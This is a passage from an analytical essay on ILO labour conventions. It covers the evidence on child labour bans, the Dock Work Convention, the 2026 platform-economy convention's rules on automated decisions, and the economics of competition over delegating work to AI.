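These figures are less exact than they look. The ILO and UNICEF had surveys from 107 countries, home to 60 per cent of the world's children, and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. Household surveys also miss many children whom traffickers or armed groups have taken from their families.

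### The two conventions

Convention No. 138, adopted in 1973, replaced older conventions on separate industries. Humanium's *C138 Minimum Age Convention, 1973* gives its minimum ages as 15 for work in general, 13 for light work and 18 for dangerous work, with some room for lower limits, such as a temporary general age of 14. The convention applies to every form of employment or work, though countries with special difficulties may limit its scope.

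Governments were slow to ratify the Minimum Age Convention, No. 138, and in 1999 the ILO adopted a narrower convention, No. 182, on the worst forms of child labour. These include slavery, trafficking, debt bondage, forced recruitment for armed conflict, sexual exploitation, the use of children in crimes such as drug trafficking, and hazardous work. Each state draws up its own list of hazardous jobs after consulting employers and workers.

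Tonga ratified Convention No. 182 on 4 August 2020. According to UN News' *Convention on worst forms of child labour receives universal ratification*, the convention thus became the first that every ILO member state had ratified, and it had gained ratifications faster than any other. Few governments would want to defend child slavery, and one worried about the cost can keep its list of hazardous jobs short.

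The same convention now applies in sub-Saharan Africa, where 21.5 per cent of children are in child labour, and in Asia and the Pacific, where 3.1 per cent are. Ratification cannot explain that difference. Income is a more plausible explanation, since nearly a quarter of children in low-income countries are in child labour, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in high-income countries.

### When a ban helps and when it hurts

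In *The Economics of Child Labor*, Basu and Van (1998) built a model in which parents send their children to work because the family would otherwise go without necessities. Swinnerton and Rogers, in a comment of the same title, set out the paper's two main assumptions. The "luxury axiom" is that a family sends its children to work only if its income from other sources is very low. The "substitution axiom" is that employers can use children in place of adults.

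Suppose a country has 100 families, each with one adult and one child, and a child does half as much work as an adult. A family needs 8 a day to live. If all the children work, employers can draw on the equivalent of 150 adults, and the adult wage is only 6. No parent can support a family on that, so the children go to work and bring each family's income up to 9.

If none of the children work, employers have only 100 adults to hire and bid their wage up to 10 a day. Parents can then support their families and keep the children at home. The same country can therefore settle into either of two equilibria, outcomes that no one has a reason to abandon on their own. A mother who keeps her child at home while everyone else's children work has only 6 a day, so she cannot reach the better outcome by herself.

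A ban could make all the families stop sending their children to work at once. Afterwards the government would hardly need to enforce it, because no parent who earns 10 wants to send a child to work. But the result depends on how far the adult wage rises when the children stop working.

| | Large wage rise | Small wage rise |
|---|---|---|
| Family income while children work | 9 | 9 |
| Family income after an effective ban | 10 | 7 |
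| Amount a family needs | 8 | 8 |
| Effect of the ban | Families are better off | Families cannot meet their needs |

When an exporter gives up child labour, foreign competition makes it more likely that adult wages will rise only slightly. If the exporter's costs go up, its customers can buy elsewhere, so it may hire fewer workers instead of paying adults much more. If rival exporters gave up child labour at the same time, customers would have fewer cheap alternatives and adult wages could rise further. This is a stronger case for acting together than Lloyd George's, because it concerns families' income as well as employers' sales. But it has little bearing on children who grow food for their households.

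A badly enforced ban can also harm children by making them work longer. Employers who risk a fine may pay children less. Suppose a family is short of 3 a day and a child earns 1 an hour, so the child works for three hours. If the child's pay falls to 0.75 an hour, the child has to work four hours to cover the same shortfall.

### Rice prices in Vietnam

Vietnam provided a test of whether higher family income reduces child labour when children's work also becomes more valuable. In 1993 the government began to lift its restrictions on rice exports. According to NBER's *Globalization Reduces Child Labor in Vietnam*, these exports more than doubled by 1998. A higher rice price gives farming families more income, which lets them keep children out of the fields (the income effect), but it also raises the value of children's work (the substitution effect). Economists cannot tell from theory alone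 which effect is larger.

Edmonds and Pavcnik, in *Does Globalization Increase Child Labor?*, used surveys of the same Vietnamese households before and after rice prices rose, and compared places where the price had risen by different amounts. Child labour fell more where the price rose more. Higher rice prices could account for almost half of the country's decline in child labour during the 1990s. Girls of secondary school age reduced their work the most, and their school attendance rose accordingly.

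Edmonds also found that child labour in Vietnam hardly changed with household spending until a family could afford enough food, and then dropped steeply. This is close to what the luxury axiom predicts. However, Vietnamese families grew the rice themselves, so they received the higher price directly. A boom in a factory export might raise the demand for children's work without helping their parents as much.

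The founders of the ILO feared that countries would use child labour to win export markets. In Vietnam, however, higher exports were associated with less child labour. Edmonds and Pavcnik concluded that sanctions on developing countries' exports were unlikely to end child labour, because they would lower export prices and make the children's families poorer.

### What national laws achieved

Conventions affect children mainly through national law, so evidence on such laws gives some idea of what conventions can achieve. American states began to restrict child labour long before the ILO existed. Whaples, an economic historian, writes that 24 states had minimum ages for factory work by 1900 and 17 more by 1910. He adds that child labour was probably already declining by 1900, so the laws may have followed the decline instead of causing it.

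If a minimum age of 14 works, it should reduce employment among 13-year-olds more than among 14-year-olds, and only in states that have the law. Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, made this comparison for 1880 to 1910 and found no effect. But her census samples were small, so a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

Feigenbaum and Russo later reached a different conclusion in *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, which uses complete census records for 1880 to 1930. They found that the laws reduced child labour considerably, but only in cities and not in the countryside. This is what one would expect if inspectors could visit factories but not farms. Their result is more believable because the data are fuller. It also means that laws can work without a treaty where children have employers whom an inspector can find.

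India's law had a much worse result. Its Child Labour Act of 1986 barred children under 14 from certain occupations, such as carpet weaving and match making, but exempted family workshops. Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2020), in *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, used employment surveys from before and after the act to compare children of the same age whose siblings were above or below the legal age limit.

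Bharadwaj and colleagues found that after the ban, children's wages fell relative to adults' and children became more likely to work. The ban applied to all ten-year-olds, but those with a brother of 13, whom it also covered, were more likely to work than those with a brother of 15, whom it did not. If the ban reduced what the 13-year-old could earn, his family had more reason to send the younger child to work.

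School enrolment also fell. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that affected households spent less, ate fewer calories and owned less than they would have without the ban. The study compares changes between families, so it does not prove that the ban raised the total number of working children in India. It is still good evidence that a weak ban can hurt the poorest families, and it matches the example of the child who has to work longer for the same income. In their VoxEU summary, the three economists suggest cash transfers and education spending as alternatives.

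India ratified both child labour conventions only in 2017, according to Chronicle India's *ILO Child Labour Convention (No. 182) Achieves Universal Ratification* (2020), so the harm came from a national ban and not from ratification. But a government that ratifies the conventions and then passes a similar law could cause the same harm.

Minimum age laws elsewhere share one of the Indian law's gaps. *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?* notes that they usually follow the principles of Conventions No. 138 and No. 182 but exclude family farms and businesses. If governments enforced the limits on other work, paid work should increase sharply at the age when it becomes legal. Researchers looked for such a jump in a group of developing countries and found no sign of enforcement, except that one country seemed to enforce its rules on light work. Differences between families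 explained 63 per cent of the variation in children's paid work, while age explained little.

Some recent laws have done better. Raising the minimum working age increased school attendance by about 3 percentage points in Malawi and 2 in Colombia, though both estimates are imprecise. It had no detectable effect in Burkina Faso. Many of the countries that raised their minimum age did so to match the ILO conventions, so conventions could plausibly help children by prompting such changes.

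### School and cash

School takes up time that children might otherwise spend working, and a missing pupil is easier to notice than a child working in a back room. Among children aged 5 to 14, 31 per cent of those in child labour are out of school, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Some of them presumably work because there is no decent school nearby, so the gap probably overstates how much work keeps children out of school. The World Policy Analysis Center's *Does prohibiting Child Labor Increase Secondary Enrollment* cites a study in Ghana in which each hour of work reduced school attendance by 0.38 hours, which suggests that work only partly displaces school.

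Compulsory schooling laws can reduce child labour too. *Regulating Child Labor* (Feigenbaum and Russo, 2020), an earlier version of the American census study, found large effects from both these laws and minimum ages. But many states adopted both kinds of law in the same period, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

Cash transfers address the family's income directly. Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor mothers if their children attended school regularly. The government randomly chose which of about 500 villages would receive the money first, so researchers could compare those villages with the ones still waiting. School enrolment rose and fewer children worked in the villages paid first. The payments depended on attendance, so the trial does not show how much unconditional cash would have achieved.

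Money can also increase the demand for a child's work. A family that buys a cow or more land may need somebody to look after it, and hiring an outsider costs more than asking a daughter. A payment tied to school attendance reduces this risk if there is a school the child can reach.

Such programmes still reach few of the children who need them. By 2023 some form of social protection covered 44 per cent of children in Latin America and the Caribbean, 22 per cent in Asia and the Pacific and 14 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The ILO and UNICEF regard social protection and schooling as two of the best defences against child labour, but say that researchers have rigorously evaluated only a few interventions.

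### Comparing countries that ratify with those that do not

Human Rights Watch (2020) welcomed Tonga's ratification, saying that ILO treaties encourage national reform and bring concrete change. Countries that ratify a convention often have better conditions, but this is weak evidence that the treaties improved them, because governments ratify more readily when they already comply. The United States, for example, has a rule against changing its law to ratify a convention.

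Suppose 5 per cent of children work in one country and 25 per cent in another. The first ratifies the minimum age convention, and ten years later the rates are 3 and 15 per cent. Comparing only the later rates would credit the convention with a gap of 12 percentage points, but the gap was 20 points before ratification. Child labour fell by 2 points in the country that ratified and by 10 in the other. Both declines were 40 per cent of the original rate, which suggests that ratification made no difference.

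The bias can also make a convention look less effective than it is. A government may ratify because it has a serious problem and wants to answer its critics, as China seems to have done with forced labour. Ratifying countries would then look bad even if the convention had helped them. Better reporting after ratification can also make them look worse.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing changes over time and by allowing for differences in income and education. They can also compare children the convention protects with those too old for it in the same country, who live under the same government and in the same economy. Another option is to use an instrument, such as a country's legal tradition, which Chau and Kanbur found to predict ratification. But legal tradition may also affect how well courts and inspectors protect children, which would make it a poor instrument.

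Boockmann (2010), in *The Effect of ILO Minimum Age Conventions on Child Labor*, found that by 1990, countries that had ratified the ILO's minimum age conventions had no less child labour and no higher school attendance than countries that had not. Data on individual children from the 1990s also gave little evidence that protection under Convention No. 138 had increased school attendance.

The second test is stronger evidence because it depends less on which countries choose to ratify. But it measures schooling, and a law could reduce child labour without raising school attendance. Both tests also predate Convention No. 182 and most ratifications of No. 138. They suggest that ratifying a convention is not enough by itself, but they are not evidence that conventions fail to help when backed by money and inspectors.

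Every ILO member state has ratified Convention No. 182, so researchers can no longer compare ratifiers with non-ratifiers. They can still compare early ratifiers with late ones, if the two groups were otherwise similar enough.

### How much of the decline conventions explain

The decline in Asia is too large and began too early for ratification to explain most of it. The number of children in child labour in Asia and the Pacific fell from 113.6 million in 2008 to 62.1 million in 2016, before India had ratified either convention. That was about three fifths of the total fall between 2008 and 2024. Income per head in the region nearly tripled between 2000 and 2024, and the poverty rate fell by more than 80 per cent after 2008. ILO and UNICEF caution that these associations do not prove causation, but the evidence from Vietnam gives good reason to think rising incomes caused much of the decline.

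Minimum age laws also cover too few children to explain the whole decline. About 61 per cent of child labour is in agriculture, most of it on family farms, and only 13 per cent is in industry. Even if conventions had led every country to pass laws that halved child labour outside agriculture, the total would have fallen by about a fifth, whereas the share of children in child labour fell by half.

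The best statistical sign that Convention No. 182 had an effect is the fall in hazardous work, which the convention prohibits for all children. The number of children in hazardous work fell by more than two thirds between 2000 and 2024, from 170.5 million to 54.0 million, while other child labour rose slightly. This pattern would make sense if governments had concentrated on the most dangerous jobs.

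Rising incomes could have produced the same pattern. A family that becomes a little richer may cut a ten-year-old's working week from 45 hours to 15. The child then leaves the hazardous category but still counts as a child labourer. Children aged 15 to 17 count only if their work is hazardous, so each one who leaves child labour also reduces the hazardous total.

Conventions probably account for a small part of the overall decline in child labour, and perhaps for a larger part of the decline in hazardous work. They gave governments a common minimum age to write into law, and the ILO's definitions made it possible to count child labourers. Their effect on slavery, trafficking and sexual exploitation is still unknown because few countries have reliable figures on these abuses.

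## The ILO's response to automation, from the 1950s to the 2026 platform convention

Most ILO conventions protect people from harm in their jobs. Automation poses a different problem because it may eliminate those jobs. The ILO has studied this problem for about seventy years, and has tried to help workers adjust while leaving employers free to automate.

### Reports and standards on automation

In 1956 the ILO's Director-General, David Morse, proposed raising awareness worldwide of what automation meant for social policy. *International Labor Organization* (1957), a summary in the journal *International Organization*, records that automation then became the main subject of his report to the 1957 conference. The ILO published the 105-page report as *Report of the Director-General. Part I, Automation and other technological developments* (1957). In the 1960s it followed the report with a series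 of bulletins, *Labour and Automation*, which collected case studies and described how different countries helped workers adjust.

Two standards from that decade deal with the effects of new machines, among other things. Under Recommendation No. 119 of 1963, on termination of employment, a firm's operational needs, which can arise from a new machine, are a valid reason for dismissing people. The firm should first try to avoid dismissals, for example by cutting overtime or retraining staff, and should consult the workers' representatives. Convention No. 122 of 1964 commits the states that ratify it to an active policy of full, productive and freely chosen employment. If the policy works, somebody who loses a job to a machine should be able to find another.

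The current Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, still relies on this approach. In *A moment of choice* (2026), his ILO report on artificial intelligence, he points to existing standards on collective dismissals, income protection and consultation during restructuring as a framework for managing the change AI will bring.

The ILO has been willing to prohibit machines on other grounds. A 1963 convention requires countries that ratify it to bar the sale of machinery whose dangerous parts have no guards. A factory in those countries could still buy a guarded press that did the work of ten people.

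### The Dock Work Convention

The ILO's most direct response to mechanization concerns ports. Gangs of dockers used to load and unload most cargo piece by piece, and many were casual workers who did not know from day to day whether they would be hired. Containers let a crane and a small crew do the same job much faster. The ILO's conference report *Social repercussions of new methods of cargo handling (docks)* (1973) covered redundancy, guaranteed wages and the end of casual hiring. The conference then adopted the *Convention concerning the social repercussions of new methods of cargo handling* (1973), known as the Dock Work Convention or Convention No. 137.

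Its preamble welcomes the new methods. Faster loading and cheaper transport may raise a country's standard of living, it reasons, and dockworkers should share in the benefits. The main duties follow from that:

- Governments must encourage permanent or regular employment for dockworkers as far as practicable.
- Dockworkers must have a minimum amount of work or a minimum income, at a level that depends on the circumstances of the country and the port.
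- Each country must keep registers of dockworkers, who have priority when employers hire for dock work.
- The registers may shrink to match the port's needs, but measures to prevent or reduce the harm to dockworkers must accompany any cut.
- Governments must encourage employers and unions to cooperate in making ports more efficient.

Suppose a port has 1,000 registered dockworkers, and containers leave enough work for only 600. The port may cut its register to 600, but it must help the other 400, for example with early pensions or retraining, and the 600 who stay have a minimum of work or income. Nothing in the convention allows a government or a union to insist on the old methods because they employ more people.

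This approach is easier to sustain against foreign competition than a limit on containers would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that containers save the port $40 million a year and that supporting the dockworkers costs $10 million. A port that buys the cranes and pays for the support is $30 million better off. It is still $10 million behind a rival that buys the cranes and pays for no support, so the argument in the ILO's Preamble still applies. But a port that refused containers would be $40 million behind that rival, and shipping lines might stop calling there.

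Even so, few states ratified the convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the social repercussions of new methods of cargo handling* lists 25 ratifications, compared with 158 for the convention on trade union rights. Twenty-one states ratified the cargo-handling convention within ten years of its adoption, and only four have done so since. Three of those four, Mauritius, Nigeria and Russia, ratified it in the two years or so after the ILO published another report on the subject, *Dock work* (2002), which may have reminded governments that the convention existed. No state has ratified it since Russia did in July 2004.

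The narrow subject explains some of this, since a country without a seaport has little reason to ratify (although Afghanistan did). It does not explain why Britain, Germany, Japan, China and the United States are not parties. The Netherlands withdrew in February 2006, which left 24 parties. Competition between Rotterdam and its great rival, Antwerp, does not easily explain the withdrawal. Belgium, where Antwerp is, never ratified, yet the Netherlands had stayed in the convention for nearly thirty years.

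No ILO convention appears to restrict a technology because it saves labour. The bans on white phosphorus and white lead protected workers' health, and manufacturers could still make matches and paint with other materials. A ban on shipping containers would have made ports give up the labour savings, so employers had an obvious reason to refuse it. Instead of seeking a ban, unions could hope to win their members a share of the gains.

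### A convention on platform work

Fifty-three years after the dock convention, the conference adopted its first convention with specific rules on automated decisions. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, covers companies that use automated decision-making to organize or facilitate paid services at a customer's request. Some send out taxi drivers, couriers or cleaners, while others give people online tasks such as labelling data. The convention includes the many workers who are self-employed, at least on paper. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that up to 435 million people did such work, according to The Straits Times' *World’s first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*. The convention would not normally cover a bank that uses similar software to manage its own tellers.

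The ILO's Governing Body put the subject on the agenda in 2023, and the conference discussed it in 2025 and 2026. On 12 June 2026 delegates adopted the text by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each government has two votes, so the United States and New Zealand governments, which both voted against, may account for four of the eight. Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, reports that fourteen governments abstained, including Canada, India, Japan and Britain. It also includes Australia, but Human Rights Watch (2026) lists Australia as voting in favour.

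If the fourteen governments cast both their votes, they account for 28 of the 36 abstentions. Very few employers' delegates can then have opposed the convention or abstained, which is surprising after their long fight over the right to strike. One reason may be how much the text leaves to national law. The Nation Thailand quotes Roberto Suarez Santos, the head of the international employers' organization, as welcoming each country's freedom to decide by its own criteria who counts as an employee. The American delegate still thought the convention went too far, and urged "extreme caution" about binding rules in fast-changing parts of the economy.

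### Notice, explanation and review

Suppose a platform's software flags a courier for suspected fraud and closes her account. If her country has ratified Convention No. 193, the platform should have told her under Article 13, before she started, that it used automated systems to monitor her or make decisions about her work, and how far these systems affected her working conditions and access to jobs. Her representatives have a right to the same information.

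Article 14 requires governments to ensure that platforms use such systems responsibly, in keeping with the ILO's fundamental principles. A platform could not, for instance, use software to pick out union organizers and give them less work.

Article 15 then gives the courier two rights, which she has to invoke herself. She can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms her working arrangements or access to work. She can also ask for a review if the platform has withheld money it owes her, suspended or closed her account, or ended her engagement. The platform must respond to either request without unreasonable delay. When governments give effect to these rights, they must make sure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement".

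The right to a review covers fewer decisions than the right to an explanation. If the software keeps a courier's account open but offers her half as many deliveries, she can probably demand an explanation but not a review. As Bot Populi points out, the rules a platform uses to assign jobs, set prices and rank workers may therefore escape review, although they largely determine what people earn. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that "suspension", as used in another article of the convention, can include hiding a worker from customers or blocking access to tasks. If courts read Article 15 the same way, some of these cases would qualify for review.

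The more serious disagreement is about what the human reviewer has to do. De Stefano reads the convention as requiring review by a person who can look at the facts, listen to the worker and reverse the decision. He says a second automated check on the same data and logic would not be a real review, because it would tend to repeat the original mistake. Bot Populi argues that the convention does not go as far as requiring such a review, and that a narrow interpretation would allow an employee to rubber-stamp the software's decision.

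De Stefano's reading fits the purpose of a review better, but the wording also allows the narrower one. A platform could hardly leave people out altogether, but the convention does not require the person involved to have the authority to overrule the software or enough time to consider the case. De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations, so employers will probably contest his interpretation. An inspector would also have difficulty telling whether the involvement is real.

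The drafting record will not help much if the dispute reaches a court. According to De Stefano, the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated Articles 14 and 15 in private, and governments had few chances to record their views. In the right-to-strike case, by contrast, the judges had a questionnaire and replies from the 1940s to argue about.

Two other provisions could weaken these rights. Article 15 applies to decisions "generated by an automated decision-making system", so a platform might try to avoid it by claiming that a manager made the decision with the software's advice. Article 24 obliges governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a platform could cite it to refuse to tell the courier which signs of fraud its software looks for. Some secrecy is reasonable, because fraudsters could use this information to evade detection. But if the courier were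 told none of the reasons for the decision, she could not show that the software was wrong.

### What the unions wanted

During the negotiations, the International Trade Union Confederation asked De Stefano to prepare a draft convention. He says his proposals do not necessarily represent the confederation's position, but they give a fair idea of what a stronger text might have contained.

| | De Stefano's draft | Convention No. 193 |
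|---|---|---|
| Information about automated systems | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review of decisions | Yes | Yes, for certain decisions |
| Semi-automated systems | Covered | Unclear for explanation and review |
| Consultation and bargaining over the systems | Specific procedures | Only the general right to bargain collectively |
| Assessment of the systems' impact | Yes | No |

The missing collective rights matter because one software change can affect thousands of people at once. If a platform alters its formula and every courier in a city loses 5 per cent of her income, no individual has lost an account or an agreed payment, so nobody has a clear right to a review. A union could try to bargain over the formula, but the convention does not give it a specific right to do so, nor does it require outside audits.

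Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, welcomed the 2026 platform convention. Human Rights Watch quotes Tom West, Privacy International's programme director, as saying that the convention recognizes the need for transparency, accountability and rights over personal data. Article 16 lets workers ask to see, correct and delete the data a platform holds on them, and restricts further use of that data. But it covers only personal data, so data that no longer identifies anyone could fall outside it. Bot Populi notes that companies already use data from workers to develop systems that may replace them.

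The conference had also planned to adopt a recommendation with more detailed guidance, but ran out of time. The draft recommendation included several provisions on transparency, so for now governments that ratify the convention must work out for themselves what a platform has to disclose.

### Exclusions and ratification

Under Article 2, a state can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers from all or part of the convention if including them would cause special problems of a substantial nature. It must consult employers and workers, explain the exclusion in its first report to the ILO, and extend coverage later where practicable. The Straits Times reports that the International Trade Union Confederation saw a risk in this clause but noted that governments would have to justify using it. The word "limited" should stop a government from excluding, say, all self-employed workers,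 who may be the majority.

The convention takes effect twelve months after two states have ratified it, the same low threshold as for the eight-hour convention. A state that ratifies early therefore has no assurance that its competitors will follow. The usual ten-year rule on withdrawal applies.

This risk is small for much platform work. Governments must apply the convention to platforms and workers operating in their territory. Only a courier in London can deliver a meal there, so all the platforms competing for that work would face the same rules. But a person in Lagos can label images for a client in London. If Britain ratified the convention and Nigeria did not, a platform could avoid the cost of explanations and reviews by giving such tasks to workers in Nigeria. The founders' argument about competition is therefore much stronger for online tasks than for taxis and deliveries.

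No state appears to have ratified the convention by mid-September 2026. If none had, it cannot take effect before September 2027. BWI's *Mauritius*, a report from an international federation of building workers' unions, describes a meeting on 7 September at which Mauritian unions urged their labour minister to ratify it.

### The ILO on artificial intelligence

Convention No. 193 regulates software that manages people but does not restrict software or machines that replace them. A taxi platform that switched to driverless cars would have no duty under the convention to keep any of its drivers, although it would still have to pay them what it owed.

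In 2026 the ILO also published three non-binding texts that deal with AI more broadly. In the ILO report to the June conference, Houngbo expects AI to change far more jobs than it eliminates. About a quarter of the world's employment is in occupations exposed to generative AI, and most of these occupations have low or moderate exposure. In high-income countries the share is 41 per cent for women and 28 per cent for men. These estimates describe what the technology could do and leave out its use in robots, so they are a weak basis for predicting job losses.

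Houngbo wants "meaningful human oversight" where AI affects recruitment, performance management and surveillance at work, and he asks the ILO's members how to secure it in practice. He also worries that people who rely too heavily on automated systems may lose some of their capacity for reasoning, creativity and empathy. A note in the report discloses that he used ChatGPT to improve the wording of some passages, then reviewed and edited everything. He thinks AI should support human counsellors in public employment offices, not replace them, but he does not suggest making this a binding rule.

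In April 2026 government, employer and worker representatives from 54 countries agreed on conclusions about AI in manufacturing, which employs almost 500 million people. The ILO news release lists recommendations on training, safety, workers' rights, social dialogue and helping firms benefit from AI's productivity. An ILO official, Frank Hagemann, said the conclusions showed that productivity and workers' protection were "not trade-offs but shared goals". That is probably true of training and safer machines, but it is harder to believe when a firm can do a worker's job more cheaply without her. The Governing Body was due to consider in November whether to approve the conclusions for distribution.

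An October 2026 working paper by ILO researchers Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan compares labour standards with five common principles of AI ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and explicability. According to a summary by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), they find much agreement on fairness, dignity and the prevention of harm. But they say ethics guidelines tend to protect the individual, and often leave out the right to organize and to bargain collectively over how an employer introduces AI. Critics see a similar gap in Convention No. 193.

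Neither Houngbo's conclusions nor the published summaries of the other two texts propose a limit on how much work employers may hand to AI, or a list of decisions that only people may make. Houngbo mentions robot taxes, but only as a possible way to pay for social protection. If they were high enough, they could also slow automation, much as the American tax of 1912 ended the production of white phosphorus matches. He also wants the ILO to help prevent a race to the bottom in labour protection, but he does not propose an agreement to restrain competition that leads countries to replace people faster than they would like.

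## How competition over AI delegation differs from competition over labour standards

An agreement to limit delegation to AI would face the same pressure as the eight-hour convention, because each member would ask what it was losing to countries that had not joined. In the games described earlier, that loss determines whether governments need only confidence in one another or also a way to punish cheating. A government could estimate the loss from limiting working hours fairly easily, but the loss from limiting delegation to AI depends on prices and abilities that are still changing.

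### What a firm gives up by keeping people

Suppose two firms make the same product, and one of them keeps people in jobs that AI could do. As a share of its costs, the saving it forgoes is roughly

saving forgone = labour share of cost × share of tasks it could delegate × (1 − AI cost ÷ human cost)

Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If a firm has that labour share and AI can do half of the tasks at half the cost of a person, the firm forgoes a saving of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 per cent of its costs, by not delegating them. If AI costs only a tenth as much as a person, the forgone saving is 27 per cent. A rival that delegates then spends 73 for every 100 that the first firm spends, so the first firm's costs are about 37 per cent higher.

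A single firm's payroll is usually less than 60 per cent of its costs, because the firm also buys materials and services. But producing those took labour too, so the 60 per cent figure is reasonable for a country where every firm in the supply chain keeps its workers. A firm that limits its own delegation to AI but buys from suppliers that do not would give up a smaller saving.

The next table shows how much more expensive the restrained firm becomes under different assumptions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, cites another researcher's estimate that people could do about 34 per cent of current job tasks remotely. The first row uses this figure as a rough guide to what software might take over without robots.

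| Share of tasks AI can do | AI costs half as much as a person | AI costs a tenth as much | AI costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 11% dearer | 22% dearer | 26% dearer |
| 50% | 18% dearer | 37% dearer | 43% dearer |
| 100% | 43% dearer | 117% dearer | 150% dearer |

Labour standards rarely cost this much. Even the large cut from 55½ to 48 hours a week in the West Riding mills would have made cloth about 9 per cent more expensive, assuming that weekly pay and output per hour stayed the same and labour made up 60 per cent of costs.

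The cost of a labour standard stays fairly stable. If a mill works 48 hours a week and its rival works 55½, the cost gap between them will be much the same next year unless the hours change. With AI, the gap can widen even if both firms keep the same policies on delegation, because AI becomes cheaper and more capable. A government might accept a limit that cost its exporters 11 per cent and find that it cost them 117 per cent ten years later, when an ILO convention would first let the government withdraw.

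Economists who doubted the founders' argument pointed out that wages and exchange rates adjust. They could adjust here too, but painfully. With wages at 60 per cent of its costs, the restrained firm would have to cut its wage bill by 45 per cent to match a rival whose costs are 27 per cent lower. In the earlier example of a rule that made labour 10 per cent more expensive, a wage cut of about 9 per cent would have been enough, even without any productivity gain. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly AI labour grows compared with factories and other physical capital, but it suggests that adjustment through wages could defeat the purpose of keeping people in work.

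The classical case for trade still holds, however. A country that keeps its people at work can import what AI makes cheaply elsewhere, and the country as a whole gains from this trade. It may become richer each year while falling further behind countries that delegate more. For most labour standards, only the country's own gain would matter much, since a country can live comfortably beside a richer one.

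### Losses without a ceiling

Even if AI were free, a firm could save no more than it spends on the work that AI can do. When AI can do half the tasks, the most a firm can save is 30 per cent of its costs, so the restrained firm's costs are at most 43 per cent higher than its competitor's. The maximum saving grows as AI becomes able to do more, but it cannot exceed labour's share of costs. A government that knew the size of the cost gap could in principle cover it with a tariff or a subsidy.

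The formula assumes that both firms make equally good products at the same speed, which may be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains. AI can also work without rest, and a company can copy it for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. If these advantages made the rival's productivity grow by 5 per cent a year relative to the restrained firm's, the rival would pass the 43 per cent ceiling in the eighth year and be 63 per cent ahead after ten years and 165 per cent ahead after twenty.

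In some markets, a slow firm cannot win business even by lowering its prices. A human trader cannot compete with an algorithm for a share price that lasts a fraction of a second, however low her pay. Grey and Segerie use algorithmic trading to show how speed can drive adoption: firms deployed it widely before exchanges had adequate circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and this contributed to flash crashes.

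A firm whose use of AI is limited is less certain to fall behind on quality and innovation than on cost, because it can often copy a better design or buy the new machine. The harm also depends on what the limit covers. A rule that only a person may dismiss an employee or refuse a loan should do little harm to innovation, because the company can still use AI in its laboratories.

### Who gains from breaking ranks

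A mill that undercut its rivals won some orders for cloth, but a large AI company could win much more. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory test cases for AI systems, includes a scenario in which two companies have platforms that can do almost any office job better and more cheaply than people. Each must choose between phasing in automation, with protections for workers, and automating fully at once. If only one automates fully at once, it dominates the market and sets the technical standard, while the other loses its clients. If both do, they earn short-term profits but cause mass unemployment and risk an emergency ban, which leaves both worse off than if both had phased in automation.

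These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but they were chosen for the test case. If the companies thought an emergency ban was likely even when only one of them automated, each would have less reason to automate alone. The small number of companies could also make an agreement easier. Britain had ten firms using white phosphorus in 1908, and the government could negotiate with all of them. An agreement among a few AI suppliers would reach thousands of employers, as long as no new supplier served the clients they turned away.

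Governments can also gain from delegation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if the government can control them, would not take bribes, build up power of their own or refuse orders out of conscience. A government that wants obedient police therefore has a reason to breach a limit it is supposed to enforce. Most labour standards restrain employers, and the state only has to supervise those employers. Myanmar, where the army itself used forced labour, was an exception and one of the ILO's hardest cases.

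Labour law can encourage employers to delegate work to AI. Employers must respect minimum wages and safety rules and pay social contributions when they hire people, but they face few similar costs when they use AI systems. If a new protection raises the cost of a person by 10 per cent, an AI system that used to cost half as much as a person now costs about 45 per cent as much. Better labour standards could therefore speed up the replacement of the workers they protect, unless governments also taxed or regulated AI.

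### Military competition

A country that shortened its working day in 1921 might lose export orders, but it had little reason to fear being invaded as a result. Limits on AI could affect military strength directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that automated labour could become the source of economic competitiveness, and that AI could let one state dominate others by force. States care about their strength relative to rivals because no higher authority guarantees their safety. The classical argument about gains from trade does not address this concern, because a country that grows richer but falls behind its rivals may still become less secure.

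Some historical evidence suggests that insecurity speeds up the adoption of technology. *Technological change and the international system* examines two hundred years of adoption and finds that countries took up new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. It attributes this to stronger competition and to leaders' desire to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. If this holds for AI, restraint would be harder among several roughly equal AI powers than in a world with one clear leader.

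Competition might also change what kind of state survives. Morgan MacInnes and others discuss this question, and technology's part in it, in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). Kulveit and colleagues expect states that hold back from automation to fall behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that competition might ensure automation happens whether or not it makes people better off in the long run.

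Grey and Segerie describe one scenario in which agreements to limit automation fail. It only illustrates what could happen, but they give reasons to take it seriously. A company may sincerely promise to be careful and then give way to its shareholders when a competitor pulls ahead. A country may sign an agreement and carry on through secret programmes or private firms. A new government may drop its predecessor's policy, as President Trump did when he rescinded a 2023 order that required developers of powerful AI models to share safety details with the American government.

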